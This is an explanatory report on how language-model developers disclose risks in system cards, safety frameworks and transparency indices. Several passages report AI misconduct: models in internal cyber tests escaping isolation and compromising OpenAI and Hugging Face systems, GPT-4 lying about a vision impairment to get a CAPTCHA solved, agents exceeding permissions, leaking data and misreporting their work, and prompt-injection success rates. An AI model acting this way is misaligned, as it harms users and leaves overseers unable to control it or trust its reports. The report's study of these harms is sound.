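# Publicly disclosed risks of large language models and the safety measures available at release

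## How language models are released and what developers publish with them

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, then trains it further on examples and graded answers so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. These models run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Many now also work as agents, browsing websites, running code and sending messages for the user. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a document about the harms it expects, the safety tests it ran and the protections it put in place.

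How much harm a model does depends on the model, the product built around it and the person using it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere. A chatbot also includes an interface, connections to other software, filters and monitoring. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces two products with one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The same question about breaking into a computer network can therefore get a different answer from each. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) names the product's wider reach and its access to a terminal, a command line for running code, as new risks. Harm also depends on the user, since advice on fasting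 that is harmless to most readers is dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

### From training to general release

Companies usually release a model in stages. During training, staff adjust the model and test it in isolated environments. In internal deployment, the company's employees use it for real work, often as a coding assistant. A limited release gives access to selected outsiders, and a general release opens the model to any customer or member of the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows nearly the same order and adds a final part on responding to incidents and disclosing them. Not every model reaches general release, and Mythos has stayed at the limited stage. General release of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can't be reversed because the developer can't withdraw the copies.

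GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through all of these stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests (tests of whether it keeps to its developers' intentions) before staff could use it. Its use was then restricted for a period before it became widely available inside the company. In a post ahead of the launch, OpenAI described some of its security preparations and left the fuller test results for the system card. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced access for a limited set of organisations on the first day, and for paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers over the following days. Developers may also publish a separate document for a limited release. OpenAI published a card for the preview of GPT-5.6, an earlier family of models, and said that it would continue testing during the preview.

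Developers test models for safety at several points along this path. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent AI evaluator METR, lists testing during training, before deployment and after deployment as examples of what companies commit to. Tests before release matter most to the release decision because their results can still change it. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), treats these tests as a guide for setting release conditions and designing safeguards. After launch, OpenAI keeps measuring the same categories of unsafe reply in live use and adjusts its safeguards as it sees fit.

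Models can also cause harm before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one case. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls that should have isolated them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models. A document published on release day comes too late to warn an outside company of such an incident. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes risks as now emerging during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

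### Model cards and system cards

The documents now released with language models descend from a much shorter one, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, often dated to its conference presentation in January 2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that a record of one to two pages accompany every released machine-learning model. They argued that buyers had no way to see a model's faults in advance, so errors came to light only after they had harmed people. One of their examples is Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student whose face commercial recognition systems failed to detect. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

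"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The main recommendation is to report results separately for different groups, and for combinations such as age and sex, because a good average can hide a high error rate for some people. The section on intended use also lists uses that are out of scope, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. The paper includes two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Both models do a single job with answers that a tester can mark right or wrong. The format is much less suited to a chatbot that people ask about tax, chest pain and divorce, because nobody can list its uses beforehand.

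Model cards have spread widely but unevenly. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards, found that having a card moderately affected how often people downloaded a model. Hugging Face's library held more than 1.7 million models by mid-2025, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues estimated that over half had incomplete documentation.

Meta is credited with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises at every stage from data to model to product. Companies have since used the name for different things. Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary readers how Facebook and Instagram rank posts, among other things. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term for long safety reports on new models, while Google mostly keeps to "model card" and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" with similar contents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for an image classifier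 alongside the system cards and their addenda.

OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as a report of its work to understand and reduce the models' safety risks before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, internal deployment, tests of biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, and safeguards and the threats they are meant to counter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers similar topics, along with user wellbeing and bias, which was the main focus of the 2018 proposal but is now one topic among many.

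Cards also change after publication. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded its description of the alignment tests' limits, corrected scores on a set of health questions after finding a misconfiguration, and added appendices on two smaller models and an agent product. Additions sometimes appear as separate documents, such as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reported test results on mental health and emotional reliance. It came out more than two months after the August version of the model, which it used for comparison. Anyone who cites a card to show what a company disclosed at launch needs the launch version.

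### Frameworks, usage policies and behaviour guidelines

A system card describes a particular model or product, while a safety framework is a standing policy that a company writes before it knows how its next model will turn out. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements. That framework covers harmful manipulation, among other risks.

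A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with the product, while a description of intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, sets out how the model should respond.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks ChatGPT how to hide an eating disorder. The Model Spec contains the principles for a good reply to a teenager. The usage policy sets out what users, and businesses that build apps on the model, may use it for. The Preparedness Framework has little bearing here because it tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Only the system card reports a measurement, in which OpenAI tested Astra on difficult conversations of this sort and found it safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. Even where OpenAI measures everyday harmful advice, such advice tends to fall outside the Preparedness Framework, the policy that can hold back a release.

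### Possible harm, test rates and rates in use

Release documents make claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a harm is possible. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that without safeguards people could misuse Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities "to cause serious damage". This warning doesn't indicate how often such misuse would happen. Two sentences later, the company reported that the safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. By Anthropic's own account, the safeguards also catch harmless requests, so this figure doesn't measure the rate of attempted harm. The company also published it on launch day, when the general public had hardly used the product.

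A stronger claim gives the rate at which a harm occurred in a test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. According to the Astra launch post, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. The 48% figure does not show how often Sol oversteps in ordinary work.

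Estimating how often a model gives unsafe replies in use requires at least two numbers besides its failure rate on a test: the share of conversations that resemble the test, and the share of failures that the product's other safeguards miss. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate. If a model fails on 10% of a test's hard prompts, one conversation in 10,000 resembles those prompts, and filters stop half of the failures, then one conversation in 200,000 ends in an unsafe reply. Whether anyone is harmed also depends on what the user does with the reply.

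Error rates in safety tests can overstate or understate the risk in actual use. OpenAI draws many of its prompts from cases that earlier models handled badly and runs them without the surrounding safeguards. Both choices raise the error rates, which OpenAI warns "are not representative of average production traffic". Tests can also understate risk because a model may recognise that it is being tested and real attackers can keep trying. In one set of tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. About one attempt in 480 still succeeded. If attempts were independent and as hard to resist as those in the test, someone who made a thousand of them would have roughly an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in one of its jailbreak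 tests by counting the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in a series.

Developers publish fewer rates measured in actual use. OpenAI states in its GPT-5.5 system card that, unless it says otherwise, the results in its system cards come from offline tests, run apart from the live service. Simulations based on real tasks fall between offline tests and measurements of live use. In one, which covered more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. However, the tasks came from one company's staff, and a flag may or may not point to damage. Relative figures also need care, because they don't show how common a problem is. In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI wrote that an update to ChatGPT had cut undesirable responses in conversations about distress by 65–80%, which could mean a fall from 10% to 3% or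 from 0.1% to 0.03%.

### What a seller's document is evidence of

A system card is good evidence of what its publisher knew, because a company that describes a risk in a dated document can't easily claim later that it was unaware of the risk. If the card doesn't mention a risk, that shows much less about what the company knew, because the company may have missed the risk or may have known about it and left it out.

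A card is indirect evidence of safety, because the reader has to trust that the developer chose suitable tests, ran them properly, reported them fully and tested something close to the product on sale. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) object to companies "checking their own homework". They point out that public information rarely gives a test's precise conditions or lets outsiders tell whether a company softened or withheld bad results, though they accept that some details are legitimately confidential. The 2018 proposal already allowed for trade secrets, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted each card to name the model's developer partly so that readers could infer conflicts of interest.

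Developers' statements about their own models deserve more weight when they are commercially damaging. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's, and Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Neither company had an obvious commercial reason to volunteer this. However, developers can also include warnings as a precaution. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that much of their content has to be there "in case something goes wrong". Outside reviewers can also disagree strongly with developers. OpenAI launched Astra as its most aligned model, but Mowshowitz, who had reviewed its card, thought it seemed "pretty misaligned".

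Readers can check the contents of the cards against other evidence. Some of it comes from the developers, who publish methods and scores that outsiders can examine to see what they measure. Researchers have run experiments on the safeguards and on people who use or argue with these models. Independent evaluators have also tested the models. Records of deployed systems show some of what happened once the public had access, and court filings contain plaintiffs' allegations about what the companies knew and could have done.

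## Which harms the release documents name

OpenAI began publishing accounts of its language models' risks before ChatGPT existed, so its documents show how the list of harms has changed over a long period. The early documents deal mainly with text that a model could write for someone with bad intentions. By 2026, the documents gave much more space to what a model can do on its own, and they regularly included tests of how models respond to users in distress.

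### Misuse, bias and dangerous capabilities, 2020–2024

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, has a section on broader impacts that covers misuse, bias and energy use. The possible misuses it lists are misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and pretexting, which means inventing a story to get information out of someone. The paper also reports that people asked to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones were right only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, which is a reason to take these misuses seriously.

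The researchers measured bias most thoroughly. They gave GPT-3 sentences about 388 occupations, and for 83% of the occupations it was more likely to continue with a word for a man than a word for a woman. They also scored how positive its words were alongside different racial terms, and the scores for "Black" were consistently low. The section doesn't discuss people who ask the model for medical or personal advice. That was not yet the obvious use, because OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to selected programmers as a tool for continuing text.

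OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a blog post that lists five limitations. The chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, was sensitive to small changes in wording, was wordy, and guessed at a user's meaning when it should have asked. It would also "sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior". The post gives no rate for any of these and doesn't mention weapons or users in distress. It is much shorter than the GPT-3 section, although anyone with an account could now use the product. OpenAI called the launch a research preview and asked for feedback on the model's weaknesses, which may partly explain the short list.

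The GPT-4 system card, from March 2023, looks much more like today's cards and covers twelve areas. Five continue earlier themes: false statements, harmful content, bias, disinformation and privacy. The others are weapons, cybersecurity, "risky emergent behaviors" such as seeking power, interactions with other systems, economic effects, the race among developers, and overreliance, by which OpenAI meant trusting the model so much that mistakes go unnoticed. The card includes advice or encouragement for self-harm under harmful content.

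More than 50 outside experts probed GPT-4 for OpenAI. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether early versions could gain resources and copy themselves, and found them ineffective at both. In one exercise, the model claimed to have a vision impairment so that a hired worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. For most of its twelve risk areas, the GPT-4 system card gives examples but doesn't report how often the problem occurs. It does report scores for avoiding false statements, where GPT-4 beat its predecessor by 19 percentage points on one internal test and 29 on another.

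OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, rates cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and model autonomy on the scale of the company's Preparedness Framework. It rates persuasion as medium risk and the other three as low. Because GPT-4o could also listen and speak, OpenAI tested for harms that a text model can't cause, such as imitating a person's voice without permission or identifying someone from a recording. Offensive text had become one topic among many. The card also briefly discusses users becoming emotionally attached to the model, but reports no measurements of this.

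### The conduct of agents

The next change came when companies gave models tools, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A tester who reads only the agent's final reply can miss a harm that occurred along the way, such as a payment nobody approved.

In the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI reports tests in simulated workplaces with email, project management and sales software. The designers made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to finish every task. Without the policy on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%. Sol leaked data in 14.1% of the tests for leaks and Astra in 4.3%. The policy, which users get by default, cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra, but made no real difference to Astra's leaks.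 Privacy harm therefore now includes an agent sending a file to the wrong place, whereas in 2023 the main worry was that a model might help identify people or repeat personal information.

Deception now also includes false or incomplete reports by a model about its own work. OpenAI measures how often a model claims to have done coding work it didn't do, and how often a model without a working search tool fails to mention this in its answer. Sol failed about four times as often as Astra on the first test and ten times as often on the second. The improvement has not been steady, though. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the GPT-6.2 card from November 2026, both new models were more likely than Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, which the card covers in a section called "Blocker Deception". Someone who relies on such a report may approve unfinished work, so this failure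 can cause harm even when the user has no hostile intent.

Tests for weapons risks changed as the models did. The experts who probed GPT-4 looked mainly at whether it would supply dangerous information. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) highlights tests of scientific ability. For one of them, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a hypothesis. Another scores new methods in computational biology separately for accuracy and novelty. Neither test involves a request for a weapon. OpenAI uses them because the same abilities could help a researcher with harmful aims, so a high score is only indirect evidence of danger.

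According to its table of contents, the launch version of OpenAI's Astra card devotes about 50 pages to alignment and to whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, and no more than one page to simulated mental health conversations. Page counts are a crude measure, because a complicated experiment needs more explanation than a table of scores, but readers still have to search for everyday harms.

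### The return of mental health

The GPT-4 card covered self-harm as a kind of content the model shouldn't produce. From 2025, OpenAI treated distress as something that develops over a conversation and that the model should recognise. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI said it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. For the addendum of 27 October, it created new test sets, including one for "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT".

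The tests have since grown more elaborate. In those for Astra, a simulated user responds to what the model writes, so a conversation can go wrong in ways that a fixed script would not contain. OpenAI measures the share of all the model's messages that comply with its policies, whereas its standard tests cover only the last reply. A separate set covers conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message reveals the danger. The tests for users under 18 cover six categories: sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists another test, MentalHealthBench, alongside the simulated conversations.

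Anthropic covers much of this under user wellbeing. Its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes tests on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating. In another card from that month, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that responses on suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects and that parts of child safety needed improvement. It also disclosed that it had largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, the standing instructions that Anthropic adds to conversations on its own website. That detail is useful because a business that builds a different product on the same model writes its own instructions, so its users may not benefit from the fix.

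Anthropic now also considers possible harm to the model itself, a subject that would have seemed out of place in 2020 and that the usual categories of harm don't cover. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a welfare assessment in the November card that includes automated interviews and findings on how the model responds to failing a task.

### The developers compared

In the table below, "measured" means a document reports a rate or score for any form of the harm, however narrow. "Mentioned" means it discusses the harm but gives no rate or score. In the 2026 columns, "absent" means the harm has no heading of its own and does not appear in the summary, although the text may still touch on it. The OpenAI column combines the cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. The Anthropic column combines those for Sonnet 5, Fable and Mythos 5.1, and Fable and Mythos 5.2.

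| Harm | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 card, 2023 | GPT-4o card, 2024 | OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Absent | Measured | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Self-harm and mental health | Absent | Measured | Mentioned | Measured | Measured |
| Emotional reliance | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Measured | Absent |
| Manipulation | Mentioned | Mentioned | Measured | Absent | Measured |
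| Bias | Measured | Mentioned | Measured | Absent | Measured |
| False statements | Mentioned | Measured | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Privacy | Absent | Mentioned | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Weapons | Absent | Mentioned | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Cyberattack | Mentioned | Mentioned | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Deception by the model | Absent | Mentioned | Measured | Measured | Measured |
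| Loss of control | Absent | Mentioned | Measured | Measured | Measured |

Many harms were at first absent from the release documents, then mentioned, and later measured, but bias and manipulation don't follow that path at OpenAI. OpenAI measured bias more carefully than any other harm for GPT-3, but the Astra card has no section on it. OpenAI tested persuasion for GPT-4o and later stopped tracking it under the Preparedness Framework. A reader who compared only the newest cards could wrongly conclude that nobody had thought of a harm they omit.

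The word "measured" also covers very different tests. For manipulation, Anthropic's entry refers to malicious influence campaigns, in which a person wants the model's help to mislead the public. These tests don't show whether the model manipulates the person it is talking to. For privacy, the two companies get the same mark in the table although their work overlaps very little. Anthropic tests multi-turn requests for help with tracking and surveillance, while OpenAI's figures concern agents that leak data.

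The harms named by other developers varied more in 2025. Google's November safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro covered weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Meta's card for Llama 4 named weapons and explosives, child safety and cyberattack as critical risks. xAI's card for Grok 4, a few pages long, reported tests for deception, political bias, sycophancy, and knowledge useful for weapons and hacking. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, included a safety evaluation in the supplement to its *Nature* article on R1 that covered discrimination, crime and other harmful behaviour. These choices partly reflect the products. A company that publishes a model's parameters can't monitor the model's conversations, so it's hard for the company to address emotional reliance after release.

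Release documents have since become more common. Free Systems' *Model Cards* index covers 28 models from nine developers, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. The researchers gathered about 476,000 words from 22 cards and found that some consist mainly of capability scores, while others give much more room to safety and behaviour. A list of named harms does not show this difference, because a harm can count as mentioned whether it gets one sentence or forty pages.

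### Emotional reliance in the GPT-4o card

Naming a harm before it occurs may not mean that a company foresaw it. The GPT-4o system card is a good test case because it warned of a harm early, and that harm later became a separate topic.

Under the heading "Anthropomorphization and emotional reliance", OpenAI wrote that people may attribute human qualities to a model and that GPT-4o's voice could strengthen this tendency. During early testing, it saw users write or speak as if they had a bond with the model, for example "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these instances appeared benign but called for research into longer periods of use. It suggested that users might need less human contact, which could help lonely people but might affect healthy relationships. It also suggested that social norms might shift, since users can interrupt the model whenever they like. It added that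 a system that completes tasks and remembers details about its user could lead to "over-reliance and dependence".

This is stronger evidence of foresight than an entry in a long list, because a card with a dozen areas of risk will match many later events by chance. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) had already warned that people might trust a humanlike conversational system too much. But OpenAI described something it had observed in its own product, and it identified memory as a feature that could make dependence more likely. After August 2024, the company couldn't plausibly claim that it had never considered attachment to ChatGPT.

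The passage doesn't show that OpenAI expected the harm in its later form. It emphasises voice, whereas the 2025 tests concerned ChatGPT's default model, which most people use by typing. It doesn't estimate how many users would become attached or connect attachment with suicide or delusions. Self-harm appears elsewhere in the card, as a type of disallowed content that outside testers looked for. A reader would have had to combine separate parts of the card to see the more serious possibility, that someone in a crisis relies on the model more than on other people and the model goes along with whatever they write.

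OpenAI had written that it intended to study emotional reliance, and in March 2025 it published research with the MIT Media Lab, including an experiment in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. But the addendum came out more than fourteen months after the card. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports OpenAI's own results from tests on emotional reliance, which used deliberately difficult cases. The earlier GPT-5 model, released a year after the warning, met the company's standards in only 50% of the tests, against 97% for the updated one.

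OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as Windows Central reports. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate implies roughly 1.2 million people. Signs of attachment do not necessarily mean that a user was harmed, and the estimate depends on how OpenAI defined and detected those signs. The 2024 card had no such estimate, and without one neither OpenAI nor its readers could tell how many users were affected.

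A critic could answer that a company can have reason to look for a harm without being able to predict its exact course. That seems right for emotional reliance, since a test with simulated users was possible in 2024. It is fair to conclude that OpenAI foresaw the general kind of harm and had reason to measure it, but the card doesn't show whether OpenAI foresaw how common or severe the harm would be.

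An early release document can cover a category of risk but miss a harm within it. The 2023 GPT-4 card had a section on interactions with other systems, but its main example was a model that used search and chemistry tools to find compounds for sale. It didn't describe separate agents looking for each other. OpenAI built tests for that behavior after the Hugging Face incident. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at similar problems, 43% included some speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them.

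## Independent scores of how complete the disclosures are

Several research groups have tried to measure how much developers disclose. Some count the facts a company discloses and others grade its practices, and their results for the same company can differ widely.

### Counting what companies disclose

The best-known score is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford and other universities has run since 2023. Foundation models include language models and image generators. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by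 discussion. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised scores by about ten points on average.

IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14. The mean was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall from 2024 is hard to interpret because only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The researchers compiled reports for six other companies from public sources, and these scored about half as high as the reports that companies wrote themselves. A score therefore partly reflects a company's willingness to write its own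 report.

Some of the decline was real, though. Meta's report on Llama 2 listed unqualified medical, financial and legal advice among the risks the company had considered. Wan and colleagues found no comparable account of restricted behaviour for Llama 4. OpenAI explained in the GPT-4 card how it detects users who break its rules and then warns, suspends or bans them. Its card for o3, a 2025 model, has much less on this.

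Companies disclosed less about safety than their overall scores suggest. Only ten of the 100 indicators fall under the headings for the model's risks and mitigations, so a company could miss all ten and still score 90. Nine of the 13 companies listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. No company reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, though such overlap can inflate a model's score. Companies also disclosed little about how people use their models.

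### How IBM's answers became points

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists each of IBM's answers with its score and the scorers' reason. One indicator is whether the developer tests the model's risks before release and publishes the results at release. IBM answered with seven numbers, from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. They come from AttaQ, a set of test prompts from IBM's research division. To get the point, a developer needs clear, quantified results on most of the risks it has listed. IBM had listed exactly the seven risks it tested with AttaQ, so it got the point. It got another for making the prompts public.

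These seven numbers are limited evidence of safety. IBM's list has no separate entry for self-harm, weapons or cyberattack. The results are for Granite 3.0, although IBM had selected Granite 3.3 as its flagship for the index. IBM also got a point for disclosing its release threshold, an average of 0.8 on AttaQ, which Granite 3.0 passed with about 0.85. IBM didn't explain in its answer why it chose 0.8, and the rule doesn't require it to.

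The evidence on safeguards is weaker still. IBM earned a point for listing its mitigations by writing one sentence, which said that it addresses safety risks during supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Another indicator covers whether the developer has measured the effect of its mitigations. IBM replied that it hadn't measured risk before applying them, because a model at that stage can't yet follow instructions and the same tests wouldn't suit it. The scorers accepted this explanation and awarded the point. Wan and colleagues count IBM among only three companies that disclose evaluations of how well their mitigations work, although IBM had made no before-and-after comparison.

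IBM also received two points for disclosing outside tests. It named the two security firms it pays to red-team some of its models and explained that the firms deliver their results to IBM. It didn't have to publish their findings to earn the points.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI's o3 one point for risk evaluation. IBM received the same score on much narrower evidence. OpenAI had published refusal scores for 13 categories of harmful content, including instructions for self-harm, as well as results on jailbreaks, false statements and bias. But it got no point for reproducibility, because its public code didn't seem to cover some risk tests, such as one that simulates attacks on a computer network. IBM therefore scored two points across these two indicators, compared with one for OpenAI.

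IBM's extra point reflects something useful, since anyone can download its prompts and check the seven scores. But the totals of 95 for IBM and 35 for OpenAI mostly reflect how many questions each company answered to the index's standard. They don't show that Granite is safer than o3 or that IBM tested its model more thoroughly than OpenAI did.

### Grades and weights

An expert panel can take the quality of the tests into account. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses such a panel for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks. Seven experts graded each domain from A to F using evidence available up to 3 June, including companies' replies to a survey, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale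 that runs to 4.3), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) graded information sharing separately from risk assessment. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-, but all three received a C+ for risk assessment. One reviewer gave a reason for low marks that a count of yes-or-no answers would miss: the reasoning that connects a test to the risk it is meant to measure "is usually absent".

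The main weakness of the panel's grades is that outsiders can't reconstruct them. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see where the reviewers disagreed. The information-sharing domain also covers more than disclosure, including a company's stance on regulation, its endorsement of a 2025 statement on superintelligence and its participation in the institute's own survey. A company could publish excellent test results and still lose marks there.

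The choice of weights can also change a company's standing. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, built an automated scorer that searches for public documents on a model. Three language models then classify each topic as covered in detail, only mentioned or absent, by majority vote. Safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of the score, while hardware, software and energy use together account for only 5%. On this measure, xAI scored about 80%, close to the top, compared with 14 out of 100 on the Stanford index.

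Newer documents may explain part of the gap, since the Stanford index scored Grok 3 and Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the documents for Grok 4.1. The scoring rules also matter, because a third of the Stanford points concern data, computing power and other inputs, and xAI earned at most three of those 34. The automated method costs less than $3 for 50 models, but it measures only whether a document covers a topic in detail, so a detailed account of a badly designed test would still score well.

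### Agents and shared models

Documents about a model may leave out the product built on it. The AI Agent Index, led by a Cambridge researcher, covers public information on 30 agents up to the end of 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, from February 2026, reports that the team found no public information for 198 of 1,350 fields. That is only about 15%, but the gaps are concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with other systems. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no third-party test results for 23.

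Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Leon Staufer, who led the update, objects that developers often report on the safety of the underlying language model but disclose little about the agent itself. This gap is serious because an agent's tools, memory and permissions create additional risks. Browser agents, which can click and fill in forms on the user's behalf, lacked 64% of the safety information the team looked for, compared with 43% for chat agents.

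The index covers prominent products from developers worth more than $1 billion, so its figures may not hold for smaller companies. An empty field means the researchers couldn't find a test, though the developer may still have run one. The cards published in 2026 came too late to be included in this edition.

Disclosure is worse on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,181 model cards collected in July 2024, of which 64,116 had a section on risks, limitations or similar topics. About 85% of those sections had no substantive risk information, and nearly all of that 85% still contained the default template. This left about 2% of all the cards with substantive risk information. Many developers had also copied their text from other cards, and removing duplicates left 2,863 distinct risks from 2,672 cards.

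They compared the developers' risks with 967 risks from researchers' taxonomies and 869 incidents in a database of media reports. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the risks that developers mentioned and 27% of the incidents. Technical failures and limitations made up 37% and 24%. The other categories were as follows:

| Category | Developers' cards | Researchers' taxonomies | Recorded incidents |
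|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers paid the least attention to malicious use relative to its share of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. These cases typically involved people using AI to deceive others, rather than a chatbot manipulating its own user. For example, fake videos were used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. One developer had described a video model's risk as "outputs realistic faces", without mentioning that this ability could be used for fraud.

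The percentages are rough. The comparison counts every mention in the cards, including copies, so a popular template has a large influence on the developers' column. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract and classify the risks, and its classifications matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50. The incidents also include cases with warehouse robots and image search. The database relies on news coverage, and someone who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot is unlikely to make the news, so the 2% for overreliance doesn't show that such harm is rare.

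### Whether longer documents are better

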